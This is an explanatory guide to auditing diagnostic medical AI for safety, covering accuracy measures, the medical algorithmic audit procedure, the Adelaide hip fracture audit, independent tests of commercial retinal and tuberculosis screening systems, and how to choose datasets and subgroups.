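# How to audit diagnostic AI for safety: testing robustness across patient groups, languages and care settings

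## What an audit of a diagnostic model is

A diagnostic model is an AI system that takes an image, a record or a description of a patient and returns a diagnosis or a probability of disease. Such models are used to find fractures on x-rays, sort chest films by urgency and flag patients who are getting worse. Developers usually report a model's average accuracy on a set of test cases. An audit is a planned investigation of how, where and for whom the model fails.

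A diagnostic model can be accurate on average and still be unsafe. It may do better than specialists on a test set but be unreliable for patients with an unusual bone disease. It may also rank patients by likelihood of fracture almost perfectly at a second hospital, yet miss a quarter of the fractures there. In 2022, researchers in Adelaide reported signs of both problems in a single hip fracture detector.

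### The basic measures

This example uses ten invented patients to show how people measure a diagnostic model. All ten have come to an emergency department with a painful hip, and four have a fracture. The model gives each x-ray a score between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability of a fracture, and the hospital treats any score above 0.35 as positive. The table also shows what would happen if slightly different images from a second x-ray machine halved all the model's scores.

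| Patient | Fracture? | Score, machine A | Positive? | Score, machine B | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.96 | yes | 0.48 | yes |
| 2 | yes | 0.84 | yes | 0.42 | yes |
| 3 | yes | 0.72 | yes | 0.36 | yes |
| 4 | no | 0.60 | yes | 0.30 | no |
| 5 | yes | 0.40 | yes | 0.20 | no |
| 6 | no | 0.20 | no | 0.10 | no |
| 7 | no | 0.12 | no | 0.06 | no |
| 8 | no | 0.08 | no | 0.04 | no |
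| 9 | no | 0.06 | no | 0.03 | no |
| 10 | no | 0.02 | no | 0.01 | no |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. On machine A it flags all four fractures, so sensitivity is 100%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model clears, here five of six, or 83%. An output counts as positive when its score is above the operating point, which somebody has to choose and which is 0.35 here. Raising it to 0.65 would remove the false alarm for patient 4, but the model would then miss patient 5's fracture.

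The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Four patients with fractures and six without make 24 pairs, and the model orders every pair correctly except patients 4 and 5. The AUC is therefore 23/24, or 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

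Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The scores on machine A average 0.40 and four patients in ten have a fracture, so the model is calibrated on average. A serious check would compare the two within bands of scores, over many more patients.

On machine B the order of the patients is unchanged and the AUC is still 0.96, but sensitivity has dropped to 75% and the average prediction is 0.20 when the true frequency is 0.40. Real models have failed in similar ways. *Toward universal representations of the living*, a 2026 paper on medical AI that has to work in more than one place, cites models for acute kidney injury that kept ranking patients well for years while their calibration deteriorated. It also cites a widely used sepsis model that was poorly calibrated and missed many cases at the commonly used operating point.

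### How an audit differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Its result is a single figure that depends on a series of earlier steps. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) traces these steps for medical imaging: code selects the patients, image processing determines which pixels reach the model, and a second system may turn free text into labels. If one of these steps is faulty, the arithmetic can still be consistent even though the result no longer describes the condition it is supposed to describe.

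External validation checks whether a model stays accurate on patients from outside the place that supplied its training data. *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection* (2025) tested two fracture detectors on 998 emergency radiographs, 413 of which showed a fracture or dislocation. One detector, BoneView, had a sensitivity of 89.3% and a specificity of 88.5%, with 44 missed injuries and 67 false alarms. A hospital needs those totals to choose a product, but an audit would also examine what the 44 missed injuries had in common.

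The boundary is not sharp. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, also from 2025, radiologists reviewed the misses as well as counting them. The algorithm overlooked an opacity in 38 examinations but still marked 25 of these as abnormal, so a doctor would have had reason to look again.

A clinical trial tests whether patients do better when clinicians use the model. In *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, the protocol of a randomised trial of fracture detection in British emergency departments, the main outcome is the proportion of patients who had an unnecessary contact with the health service. A test on stored images cannot measure this, because it does not show whether a missed fracture brought a patient back to the emergency department or a false alarm sent one to a fracture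 clinic unnecessarily.

Trials are also slow and expensive. Oakden-Rayner (2021), a radiologist, accepts in the doctoral thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* that trials provide the best evidence, but argues for audits because most systems will reach clinics without a trial. The thesis gives the example of older software for reading mammograms, which American screening programmes adopted widely in the 1990s and 2000s after promising laboratory results, but which brought no clinical benefit. An audit is still useful after a trial, because a model that benefits patients on average can harm a particular group. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a 2024 protocol for a systematic review that aims to count how many randomised trials describe subgroups and errors.

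Definitions of an audit differ in how much the auditor must decide beforehand. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe an audit as a systematic evaluation against predetermined criteria and recommend treating it as a hypothesis test. This suits a regulator checking compliance. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, start with a wider search because they want evaluators to look for the worst mistake a system could make rather than the best performance it can achieve. Auditors can't write criteria in advance for mistakes they haven't thought of. If a system performs poorly in a small group of patients, Liu, Glocker and colleagues treat the result as a lead to follow up in a sample large enough to confirm it.

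Their vocabulary is useful outside their own procedure. An error is any inaccurate output, including one that falls short of expected performance or could do harm if nobody catches it in time. They also count some correct answers as errors, such as those from a skin cancer model that responds to the surgeon's ink marks and ignores the lesion, because that model could still be wrong about the next patient. A failure mode is a tendency to err repeatedly under identifiable conditions, such as missing fractures whenever the bone is deformed.

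A subgroup is a set of cases that share a feature of the patient, the disease, the equipment or the language. Robustness is how well a model's accuracy holds when an input changes in ways that should not affect the diagnosis. Auditors test robustness with perturbations, which are controlled changes of this kind, such as slightly blurring an image or adding a spelling error to a note.

### The five steps

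Liu and colleagues adapted their procedure from a 2020 framework by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues for auditing AI inside companies. The procedure has five steps: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Both developers and hospital staff can carry it out. Hospital staff cannot alter the model, but they decide how to use it.

During scoping, the auditor writes down the model's intended use (the task, the patients, the users and the place in the care pathway) and its intended impact on health care. The hip model was meant to detect fractures at the upper end of the thigh bone, after which the patient would be admitted under an orthopaedic team. The hope was that this would lead to quicker surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The auditor also lists any outcomes that must never occur because they would be as serious as operating on the wrong limb.

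Mapping first identifies the people and materials the audit needs, then the risks. One map traces data through the AI system and records weaknesses known from earlier evidence. Another traces the patient's path through care, showing what happens before the model receives an image, who acts on the output, and which safeguards would catch a mistake. This second map requires clinical knowledge, so a developer working alone is likely to get it wrong.

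In the third step the auditor gathers the documents and materials (the "artifacts") that the maps call for, including test data, data from live use, a description of the model and its version, and the results of earlier evaluations. Liu and colleagues give the complete training data a low priority because a deep learning model can make almost no errors on the cases it learned from and still do badly on new ones. They prefer a datasheet, a structured account of where the data came from and whom they include, because it shows which groups are scarce in the training data, and those groups are an obvious place to look for failures.

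Testing, the fourth step, is the hardest to standardise. It has three parts:

- In exploratory error analysis, the auditor examines the false positives and false negatives one at a time, looking for shared features and for mistakes that no human would make.
- In subgroup testing, the auditor measures performance separately in groups of cases. Some groups come from the usual table of patient characteristics, such as age and sex. Experts define others from their knowledge of the task, and these often need fresh labels because the distinction is hidden in the data. The error analysis may suggest more.
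- In adversarial testing, the auditor changes inputs, or seeks out difficult ones, to see how the model behaves in bad conditions.

In computer science, an adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed from the model itself to cause an error. Liu and colleagues use "adversarial" more loosely, for almost any "what if" test of the inputs. Their example is a set of experiments by DeGrave and colleagues, which showed that, even without an attacker, the left and right markers on the film and the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest x-rays.

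In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the model's intended use and impact. They reassess the risks and recommend whether to keep using the model, change it, restrict it or withdraw it, sometimes using minimum performance levels that everyone agreed on beforehand.

### Ranking the risks

The main tool of the mapping step is failure modes and effects analysis, which comes from engineering. A team goes through a process stage by stage, lists what could go wrong at each stage and works out the consequences. The team then gives each failure a risk priority number, which combines scores for severity (how bad the effects would be), occurrence (how likely the failure is) and detection (how well existing checks would catch it before it did harm).

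The hip fracture team scored severity from 1, for a failure that injures nobody and needs no intervention, to 4, for one that could injure or kill. It scored occurrence from 1, for a failure that happens at most once in six months, to 4, for one that happens several times a day. The team didn't score detection because most of the failures would have been hard to spot in the existing workflow, so detection scores would have been much the same for every risk.

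Liu and colleagues say that the resulting number does not measure safety and that nobody should set a cutoff on it. The scores are judgements on an arbitrary scale. If a team multiplies severity by occurrence, as engineers commonly do, a failure that could kill a patient but happens at most twice a year gets 4 × 1 = 4, and a harmless glitch that happens several times a day gets 1 × 4 = 4. Any cutoff would accept both or reject both, though no hospital would regard them as equivalent.

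A team can use the number to rank risks, which helps it decide what to test first and which subgroup is worth the cost of labelling. The number also gives the next audit a baseline. But the ranking leaves out any failure that nobody foresaw, and Liu and colleagues warn that these analyses are often incomplete and hard to reproduce.

### What an outsider can test

Companies rarely hand over a model's code and parameters, so an outside auditor usually has black-box access, through a web portal or programming interface that accepts cases and returns outputs. With labelled cases, auditors can measure sensitivity and specificity in any subgroup. They can also submit altered copies of the same image or text, or send the identical input twice, to see whether the answer changes. If the interface returns a score as well as a verdict, they can also calculate the AUC, check calibration and try other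 operating points.

Liu and colleagues think this provides most of the benefit of full access. Cen and Alur take a similar position for different reasons. They think every auditor should have at least black-box access, because the evidence comes from how the actual system behaves and the same tests still work after the developer has rebuilt the system's internals. They concede that this access cannot reveal whether the developer followed good practice.

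Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than query a model. With white-box access, to the model's weights and internal calculations, an auditor can compute adversarial perturbations directly from its gradients, which show how each small change in the input would move the output. Auditors can search for these perturbations by queries alone, but less efficiently. They also need white-box access to study the model's internal mechanisms and to retrain it to expose dormant behaviour. Without what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, to training data, documentation and details of deployment, an auditor can seldom trace a failure to its cause.

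They also point out that queries do not test the parts of a system separately. In the hip fracture detector, for example, helper models screened out hips with metal implants before the fracture model processed anything, so someone with access only to the interface would have trouble telling which component caused an error.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with rare failures that ordinary test sets do not trigger, and their case is strong for those failures. An auditor can observe directly from outputs whether a diagnostic model loses accuracy on blurred images, or loses more in one group of patients than another. It is harder to explain the loss or rule out a worst case from outputs alone.

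### The hip fracture audit

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, applied the procedure to a model that some of them had built. They had trained it on 45,786 hip x-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, 4,861 of them with fractures. To compare it with people, they selected x-rays of 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips from emergency patients whose images had not been used in training. Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read the same 400 images on diagnostic monitors.

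The model's AUC was 0.994, against 0.969 for the radiologists. Some of that lead comes from the scoring. Readers could answer "definitely fracture", "no fracture" or one of two hedged options, and the main analysis counted only "definitely fracture" as positive. When the team also counted hedged answers in favour of a fracture, the readers' AUC rose to 0.985. The readers also lacked the clinical information that radiologists normally have. Still, the model was clearly very good, and many accuracy studies would have stopped there.

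The team had used development data to fix the operating point at 0.62, to match the sensitivity of the best human reader. On the 400 images, the model had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%, with nine missed fractures and one false alarm. The team then ran the unchanged model on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them fractured. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly different from the result in Adelaide. But at the same operating point, the model missed ten of the 40 fractures, a sensitivity of 75%. The team judged that it would be clinically unusable there.

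Forty fractures is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop in sensitivity, because the 95% confidence interval for 30 out of 40 runs from roughly 60% to 86%. To bring sensitivity back above 95%, the team had to lower the operating point from 0.62 to 0.0001, which gave a specificity of 87.8%. They chose that value using the same 81 images, so results would probably be somewhat worse on new Stanford patients.

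Machine B in the table of invented patients shows the same pattern. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high while all the scores fall. Why they fell at Stanford is unknown. In an earlier draft of the paper, included in Oakden-Rayner's thesis, the team wrote that they had no reasonable explanation and had expected sensitivity to stay fairly stable if the AUC did. External validation exposed the problem only because the team reported sensitivity at an operating point fixed in advance.

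The planned subgroup tests found few problems. The model's AUC was at least 0.988 for both sexes and in every age band. Subtle fractures were the only type on which the radiologists did better than the model (0.982 against 0.964), and there were just nine of them. The team had no data on race or ethnicity, so it could not test for differences between those groups.

Exploratory error analysis found a weakness that the planned subgroup analysis had missed. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors saw hips with abnormal bones or joints more often than expected. The team then labelled all such cases in the 400 images and found six, each with either a severely deformed femoral head or Paget's disease, a disorder of bone renewal that leaves bones enlarged and misshapen. The model had got three of the six wrong, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% for the whole set.

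Three out of six is very thin evidence. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 88%, and even that overstates the evidence, because the radiologist noticed the pattern in the same errors that were then used to calculate the rate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that readers may doubt the statistical reliability of such findings, but they reply that the purpose was to discover possible sources of harm, and that demonstrating a robust effect is a separate task. This defence is fair as long as nobody quotes the 50% as an established rate. The audit cautiously recommended further monitoring of false alarms in deformed hips, and excluding such hips from the intended use if more cases confirmed a failure mode.

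The same review also found a surprising error: the model had missed a widely displaced fracture that a person would have found easy to spot. Access to the model's internals helped a little in explaining why. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the output suggested that the model relied on the inner curve of the hip, known as Shenton's line, and often ignored the outer edge of the bone. In this patient, the displaced fragments may have lined up into a false but plausible curve. The team offered this explanation as a guess because a single error isn't enough to confirm it.

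### Practice since 2022

The medical algorithmic audit originated as a method in two papers, the procedure and the hip fracture study, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published on the same day in April 2022. The hip fracture team had searched for earlier audits of medical AI and reported none, but according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), the organisation Eticas had published one in 2021 on behalf of the Inter-American Development Bank. That audit covered Robot Laura, a system used in Brazilian hospitals that estimates a patient's risk of deterioration from the last five sets of vital signs. Eticas interviewed developers and clinical staff, examined the handling of personal data and found that results differed by age and sex.

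Proposals for audits still outnumber completed audits. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it, and found 58. About a third concerned health care, the largest field. Nearly two thirds of the 58 proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues want auditors to examine whole systems because many failures arise where components interact with each other or their surroundings. The trouble at Stanford fits that description, since the model was the same and only the hospital had changed.

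*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) presents ModelAuditor, an agent built on a language model that automates some of this work. Given a trained clinical model and a set of test cases, it chooses suitable measures and simulated changes in the data, runs the tests and writes a report. That covers much of the testing step, but the finding about abnormal bones came from someone looking at the errors and recognising a disease that no label had recorded.

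Radiologists have done the same with models that write reports. For *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (2026), one radiologist read 100 reports that a model had generated from chest x-rays. Recurring faults included findings on the wrong side of the body and statements that reversed a negation or the degree of certainty. No second reader checked these judgments, so the study offers its list as hypotheses for targeted testing, much as the hip fracture team did.

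Auditing has also begun to extend beyond a model's release. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a 2026 guide to evidence for such products, recommends that before a device goes on sale, manufacturers plan how they will monitor subgroups. These include groups defined by make of scanner and type of ECG machine, as well as by age, sex and accompanying illness.

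## Which models and which patient data to test

The choice of model and patient cases limits what an auditor can conclude.

### The product, a stand-in or a class of models

An audit can test a product that clinics use, such as version 3.0.0 of EyeArt, which screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. It can test a stand-in, a model that the auditors build with the same architecture as a product. Or it can test several models to draw a conclusion about a whole class, such as software that screens chest x-rays for tuberculosis.

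Stand-ins cost little to build, and auditors who build one have white-box access to it. But an architecture is only the arrangement of a network's layers, and the network's response to an x-ray depends on its weights, which depend on the images it was trained on. A product also has its own image processing and operating point, and sometimes helper models like those in the Adelaide hip fracture detector. A failure in a stand-in therefore shows that a network of this design can fail in this way after this training. To find out whether the product fails too, somebody has to test it on the altered images.

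In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) trained a network on 600 x-rays from a public dataset and used it to draw conclusions about systems in Nigerian clinics.

Models for the same task can behave very differently. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) ran eight commercial systems, all neural networks, on the same retinal photographs from English patients. The systems flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of patients with no visible disease, so one product's false-alarm rate does not predict another's.

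A claim about a whole class of models is more convincing when several companies' products share the same weakness. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 products in South Africa, and 11 did better in people aged 15 to 34 than in people aged 55 or over. The x-rays may be part of the cause, since older people's lungs are more often scarred and human readers also struggle with their x-rays.

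### Versions, settings and matched pairs

Audit results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Qin and colleagues found that the right threshold for detecting tuberculosis differed even between versions of the same product. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can replace it without changing the name, so the auditor should ask for a fixed version and record the test dates.

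The auditor should also test each system at the operating point the clinic will use. According to Rudnicka and colleagues, six of the eight retinal systems came with a second operating point, designed for more severe disease, which raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the patients who needed referral.

With a language model, the instructions and sampling settings matter too. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, gave eight models the same instructions, set the temperature (which controls how random the wording is) to zero and submitted every case three times. The results describe those models under Xia's instructions. A hospital product built on one of them would have its own instructions and perhaps its own sources of information, so testing the bare model only approximates testing the product.

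Xia chose the models so that they could be compared in pairs. GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol belong to the same generation, so comparing them gives some idea of whether capability affects robustness. MedGemma 1.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B are the same size and share a base, but only MedGemma has had further training on medical material, known as medical fine-tuning. If one proved more robust, fine-tuning would be the likely reason. Comparing MedGemma with GPT-6.2 Astra could not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the two models differ in almost every way.

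The MedGemma pair revealed little. When Xia submitted each case three times, MedGemma gave the same leading diagnosis every time in only 17.8% of cases, and Gemma in 27.3%. Xia left both out of the main analysis, along with a third unstable model. That is reasonable, but it limits the conclusion to stronger models, and a clinic with a poor internet connection might well run a small one on its own computer. An auditor who plans to exclude unstable models should set the cutoff before seeing any results.

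### Independent tests of commercial systems

Vendors' own studies tend to overstate how well their products perform, so the most useful evidence comes from outsiders who run several products on the same cases. *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) describes how the English team did this. Each vendor first received 6,268 old photographs without diagnoses. The vendor processed them on its own computers, the team processed them with the vendor's software on a hospital server, and the two sides compared outputs to check that the installed copy behaved like the original. After this check, the team processed 1.2 million photographs from 202,886 screening visits in North East London. Getting from the invitation to a verified installation took between 96 and 460 days.

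The main measure was how well each system detected referable retinopathy, damage serious enough to send the patient to a hospital eye service. NEC's system had the highest sensitivity, 98.7%, but a specificity of only 30.5%. EyeArt had almost the same sensitivity, 98.2%, with a specificity of 60.2%. Operating points alone can't explain such a large difference in specificity. For the most advanced disease, the systems were much closer, with sensitivities between 95.8% and 99.5%.

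*Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (International Centre for Eye Health, 2026) reports a similar comparison of four systems on photographs from a screening programme in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania. It was the first of its kind in an African population, but it was too small to determine which system was best.

For tuberculosis, the World Health Organization's minimum target for a triage test is 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. In South Africa, Qin and colleagues found that two products, Lunit and Nexus, came close, each with a specificity of about 67% at 90% sensitivity. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven products on outpatients with a cough in seven countries of Africa and Asia. Three met the target: CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit's INSIGHT CXR.

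| Test | Took part | Cases analysed | Spread of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, England | 8 of 25 vendors | 201,438 screening visits | Sensitivity 83.7% to 98.7%, specificity 30.5% to 86.5% |
| Retinal photographs, Tanzania | 4 of 26 systems identified | 689 people | Sensitivity 83.9% to 93.7%, specificity 70.3% to 79.0% |
| Chest x-rays, South Africa | 10 of 13 companies, plus 2 that asked to join | 774 people | Specificity 32.5% to 67.7% at the threshold nearest 90% sensitivity |
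| Chest x-rays, seven countries | 7 products | 3,901 people | Specificity 30.9% to 73.5% at 90% sensitivity |

A product's rank in one place poorly predicts its rank in another. CAD4TB had the highest specificity of the seven products in the multi-country test but came seventh of 12 in South Africa. Three brands of retinal software were tested in both England and Tanzania, and their order by sensitivity also changed. The English sensitivities below count photographs as needing referral if human graders could not grade them, which brings the sensitivities closer to the Tanzanian figures.

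| System | Sensitivity, England | Specificity, England | Sensitivity, Tanzania | Specificity, Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OphtAI | 83.5% | 74.5% | 83.9% | 79.0% |
| Remidio | 80.3% | 80.9% | 93.7% | 70.3% |
| MONA | 75.2% | 86.5% | 89.5% | 76.8% |

OphtAI was the most sensitive of the three systems in England and the least sensitive in Tanzania. The two tests may have used different versions or different rules for a positive result. The patients differed too, as 55% of the Tanzanians had referable disease, compared with about 12% of the English visits. Whatever the reason, a Tanzanian programme that cared most about sensitivity and relied on the English ranking would have bought the least sensitive system for its patients.

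### When vendors decline

Seventeen of the 25 vendors did not complete the English test. Some gave reasons for withdrawing, including a tight deadline, software that produced no specific result for diabetic retinopathy, and doubt that their system would perform well on the London photographs. Rudnicka and colleagues suspect that the same doubt kept other vendors away. They add that the eight vendors who took part may have developed their systems on populations similar to the one tested.

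This bias affects some conclusions more than others. The English result for EyeArt 3.0.0 still applies to that version, regardless of which other companies refused. But the average of the eight systems probably overstates how well retinal software in general would do in London, and a claim that "commercial systems" are safe for some group of patients would rest on results from the companies most confident of passing.

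A hospital can't use a result without knowing which product it describes, though anonymity might persuade more vendors to join. Rudnicka and colleagues found two earlier large comparisons of several vendors, only one of which named the vendors. Auditors should at least list every company they approached and the reasons for any refusals. A health service has more leverage than a researcher, because it can refuse to buy a product that the vendor won't submit for testing.

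### Cases the model has not seen

Because a model can do far better on its training cases than on new ones, the safest test cases are ones that no developer has held. The Stop TB Partnership keeps a private archive of 30,957 chest x-rays for testing commercial products. In the South African study, the team installed the software on the Partnership's server or on a rented one, and developers saw only four x-rays beforehand, none of which counted in the results. If an auditor sends cases to a vendor's servers instead, the vendor may be able to keep them, and the next audit will need new cases.

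The training and test data need to come from different patients, not just different image files, because a model may recognise an eye it was trained on. The London team therefore drew its 6,268 trial photographs from people who did not appear in the main test. It also stored the diagnoses separately. The team could state that no developer had trained on the London programme's photographs, which matters because one participant, NEC, supplies the database that holds them.

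Auditors can rarely get such a statement for general-purpose language models, which developers train on much of the public internet. Auditors should assume that any published case or exam question was in the model's training data.

### Errors in the reference diagnosis

An audit counts an output as wrong when it disagrees with the reference diagnosis, which may itself be wrong. In London, senior graders check every visit where the first grader finds retinopathy, but only 10% of visits where the first grader finds none. If the first grader misses early disease, the visit usually stays on record as healthy. The audit then counts a model's detection of that disease as a false positive and a miss as a correct answer. Rudnicka and colleagues cite estimates that human graders miss 11% of mild cases and 2% to 4% of referable ones.

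Such errors distort an audit most when they are more common in one group than another. First-round graders in London and a second centre correctly referred 97.7% of patients aged 30 to 44 with active proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous form, but only 91.7% of those aged 75 or over. If mistakes are concentrated in older patients, the audit could show a false gap between age groups or hide a real one.

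Laboratory tests can also miss tuberculosis. Qin and colleagues counted people as having the disease if their sputum tested positive on either a culture or a rapid molecular test. Of the 258 cases, 57 had a negative culture and 38 a negative molecular test, so either test alone would have mislabelled some cases as healthy. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* (2026) describes four people who had a negative molecular test at first or could not cough up a sample. Doctors confirmed their tuberculosis only after inducing sputum and culturing it.

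An auditor can estimate how often the reference is wrong by asking independent experts to re-examine a random sample from each group. The sample has to include cases labeled healthy in the reference, because nobody else is likely to check those.

### Real records, prevalence and setting

Vignettes (short invented case histories) are convenient because they involve no patient's private data, can cover rare diseases and have a known intended answer. But an author tends to include the facts that point to the diagnosis and leave out the rest. Gabriel and Yusuf tested language models on 20 vignettes they wrote themselves. Such a test can reveal a possible weakness but gives little evidence of how often it would affect patients.

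Real records can be tidier than everyday practice. Xia used 400 records from a single Shanghai hospital and excluded follow-up visits, referrals and any records with missing data. Records can also reveal the diagnosis. Xia removed diagnoses, prescriptions and referral destinations but left in the department name. The cases covered 35 common conditions in seven specialties, so the word "cardiology" rules out most of them.

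Image collections raise the same problem. The London set included very small photographs and some of an eyelid or a hand, because a screening programme produces those too. The auditor needs a rule for cases that nobody can grade. MONA's sensitivity in London was 84.2% when Rudnicka and colleagues excluded these cases and 75.2% when they counted them as needing referral.

Prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, affects how often a positive result is correct. A third of Qin and colleagues' sample had tuberculosis, because they took all 258 cases from the survey and added twice as many people without it. At its threshold for 90% sensitivity, Lunit would flag about 232 people with tuberculosis and 167 without, so 58% of its positives would be correct. They also modelled 9,000 people with a prevalence of 2%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, Lunit would flag about 162 of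 the 180 people with tuberculosis and 2,850 of those without it, so only 5% of its positives would be correct.

Adding extra cases of a disease is a sensible way to measure sensitivity, provided the auditor recalculates the share of positive results that are correct using the prevalence in the clinic. Adding cases doesn't correct for patients missing from the sample. In the South African survey, people with no symptoms and a clear x-ray never had a sputum test, so the sample omitted any tuberculosis among them. Qin and colleagues think their sensitivity estimates are too high for that reason.

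The cases should also come from the setting named in the conclusion. An earlier study had found that CAD4TB, a commercial product, reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 50 on its 100-point scale. In South Africa, the same version had only 64% sensitivity at that threshold and needed a threshold of 3 to reach 90%. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (2021) found that the x-ray equipment also affected the performance of some products.

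### Questions that models can answer without the image

A dataset can pass all these checks and still be useless for testing how a model reads images, if the text alone is enough to answer the questions. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case history with one or more images, and the models were given the questions both with and without the images.

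Without images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. The older GPT-4o lost 29.6 percentage points on NEJM and one point on JAMA. GPT-4o appeared to depend heavily on images in the NEJM set but hardly at all in the JAMA set, and most of that difference must come from the questions.

Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image. Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. Without the images, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored about the same as GPT-5, while GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer.

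The models got part of their help from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, which is chance level. The models may have learned which diagnoses tend to appear together, or memorised questions that were available online. Gu and colleagues see the guessing as a sign of brittleness and say GPT-4o's refusals may have been more appropriate. This criticism of the guessing is a little harsh, since the prompt told the models to reply only with an option.

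The results also don't show that the models ignored images. In another test of 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's score dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues stress the drop, but the text hadn't changed, so GPT-5 could hardly have chosen the new answer about half the time without using the image.

All six models have since been superseded, but the problem with the questions remains. Suppose an auditor tests GPT-5 by blurring the images in the JAMA set. Removing the images altogether lowers the model's score by 3.7 points, so blurring them is unlikely to lower it much more unless the blurred images mislead the model. The auditor would report that the model is robust to blur, even though the test could hardly have detected a problem.

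Fixing this takes little extra work. Before altering any images, the auditor runs every model on the questions with the images removed and reports that score beside the normal one. The difference between the two scores is roughly the most that damaging the images could lower the normal score. If the difference is small, the auditor needs other questions. The same check works for text. An auditor using records like Xia's could submit only the age, sex and department and see how often the model still names the right disease.

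### A checklist for accepting a dataset

An auditor should be able to answer these questions before using a dataset:

- Do the patients, equipment and stage of care match the setting that the conclusion will name?
- Could the developer have trained on these cases, or on other images of the same patients? If the data are public, assume so.
- Does anything in the input give the diagnosis away, such as a prescription or a department?
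- Who made the reference diagnosis, and did anyone check the negative cases as well as the positive ones?
- Are the poor and ungradable cases still in the set, with a written rule for scoring them?
- How did cases enter the set, and how does the share with the disease compare with the clinic's?
- How well does each model score when the image or the main text is missing?
- Does the dataset record the features that define the groups to be compared? Qin and colleagues had no data on ethnicity, so they could not compare ethnic groups.

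## Subgroups: which patients and settings to compare

An auditor could divide a few thousand patients into many subgroups but has enough cases to test only a few. Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of subgroup, based on patient characteristics, knowledge of the task and the model's errors. These don't all support equally firm conclusions.

| Source of the subgroup | When the auditor fixes it | Labelling needed | What a poor result supports |
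|---|---|---|---|
| Patient characteristics, such as age over 75 | Before testing | Usually none | A firm conclusion if the auditor planned for enough cases, otherwise a lead |
| Knowledge of the task, such as partly solid lung nodules | Before testing | New expert labels on the test cases | A firm conclusion if the auditor planned for enough cases, otherwise a lead |
| The model's errors, such as the abnormal bones in the Adelaide hip audit | After seeing the results | New labels on all test cases, including those the model got right | A lead to check on new cases |

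Liu and colleagues are stricter than this table and treat every poor subgroup result as a lead to investigate, partly because an auditor who tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level will, on average, flag one by chance. That is a sensible default, but too cautious when the auditor named the group beforehand and collected enough cases to measure it. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes some studies that include enough cases for a precise result in each subgroup and others that simply report the subgroup figures with confidence intervals.

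### Hidden stratification

A single diagnosis often covers several kinds of case that look different and carry different risks. If nobody has labelled them separately, average performance can hide a failure in one of them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this problem hidden stratification.

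One study's clearest example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and shows up clearly on an x-ray. The researchers examined a copy of a well-known network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest x-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors, noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, and then labelled the test x-rays for drains. The model's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a visible drain and 0.77 without one.

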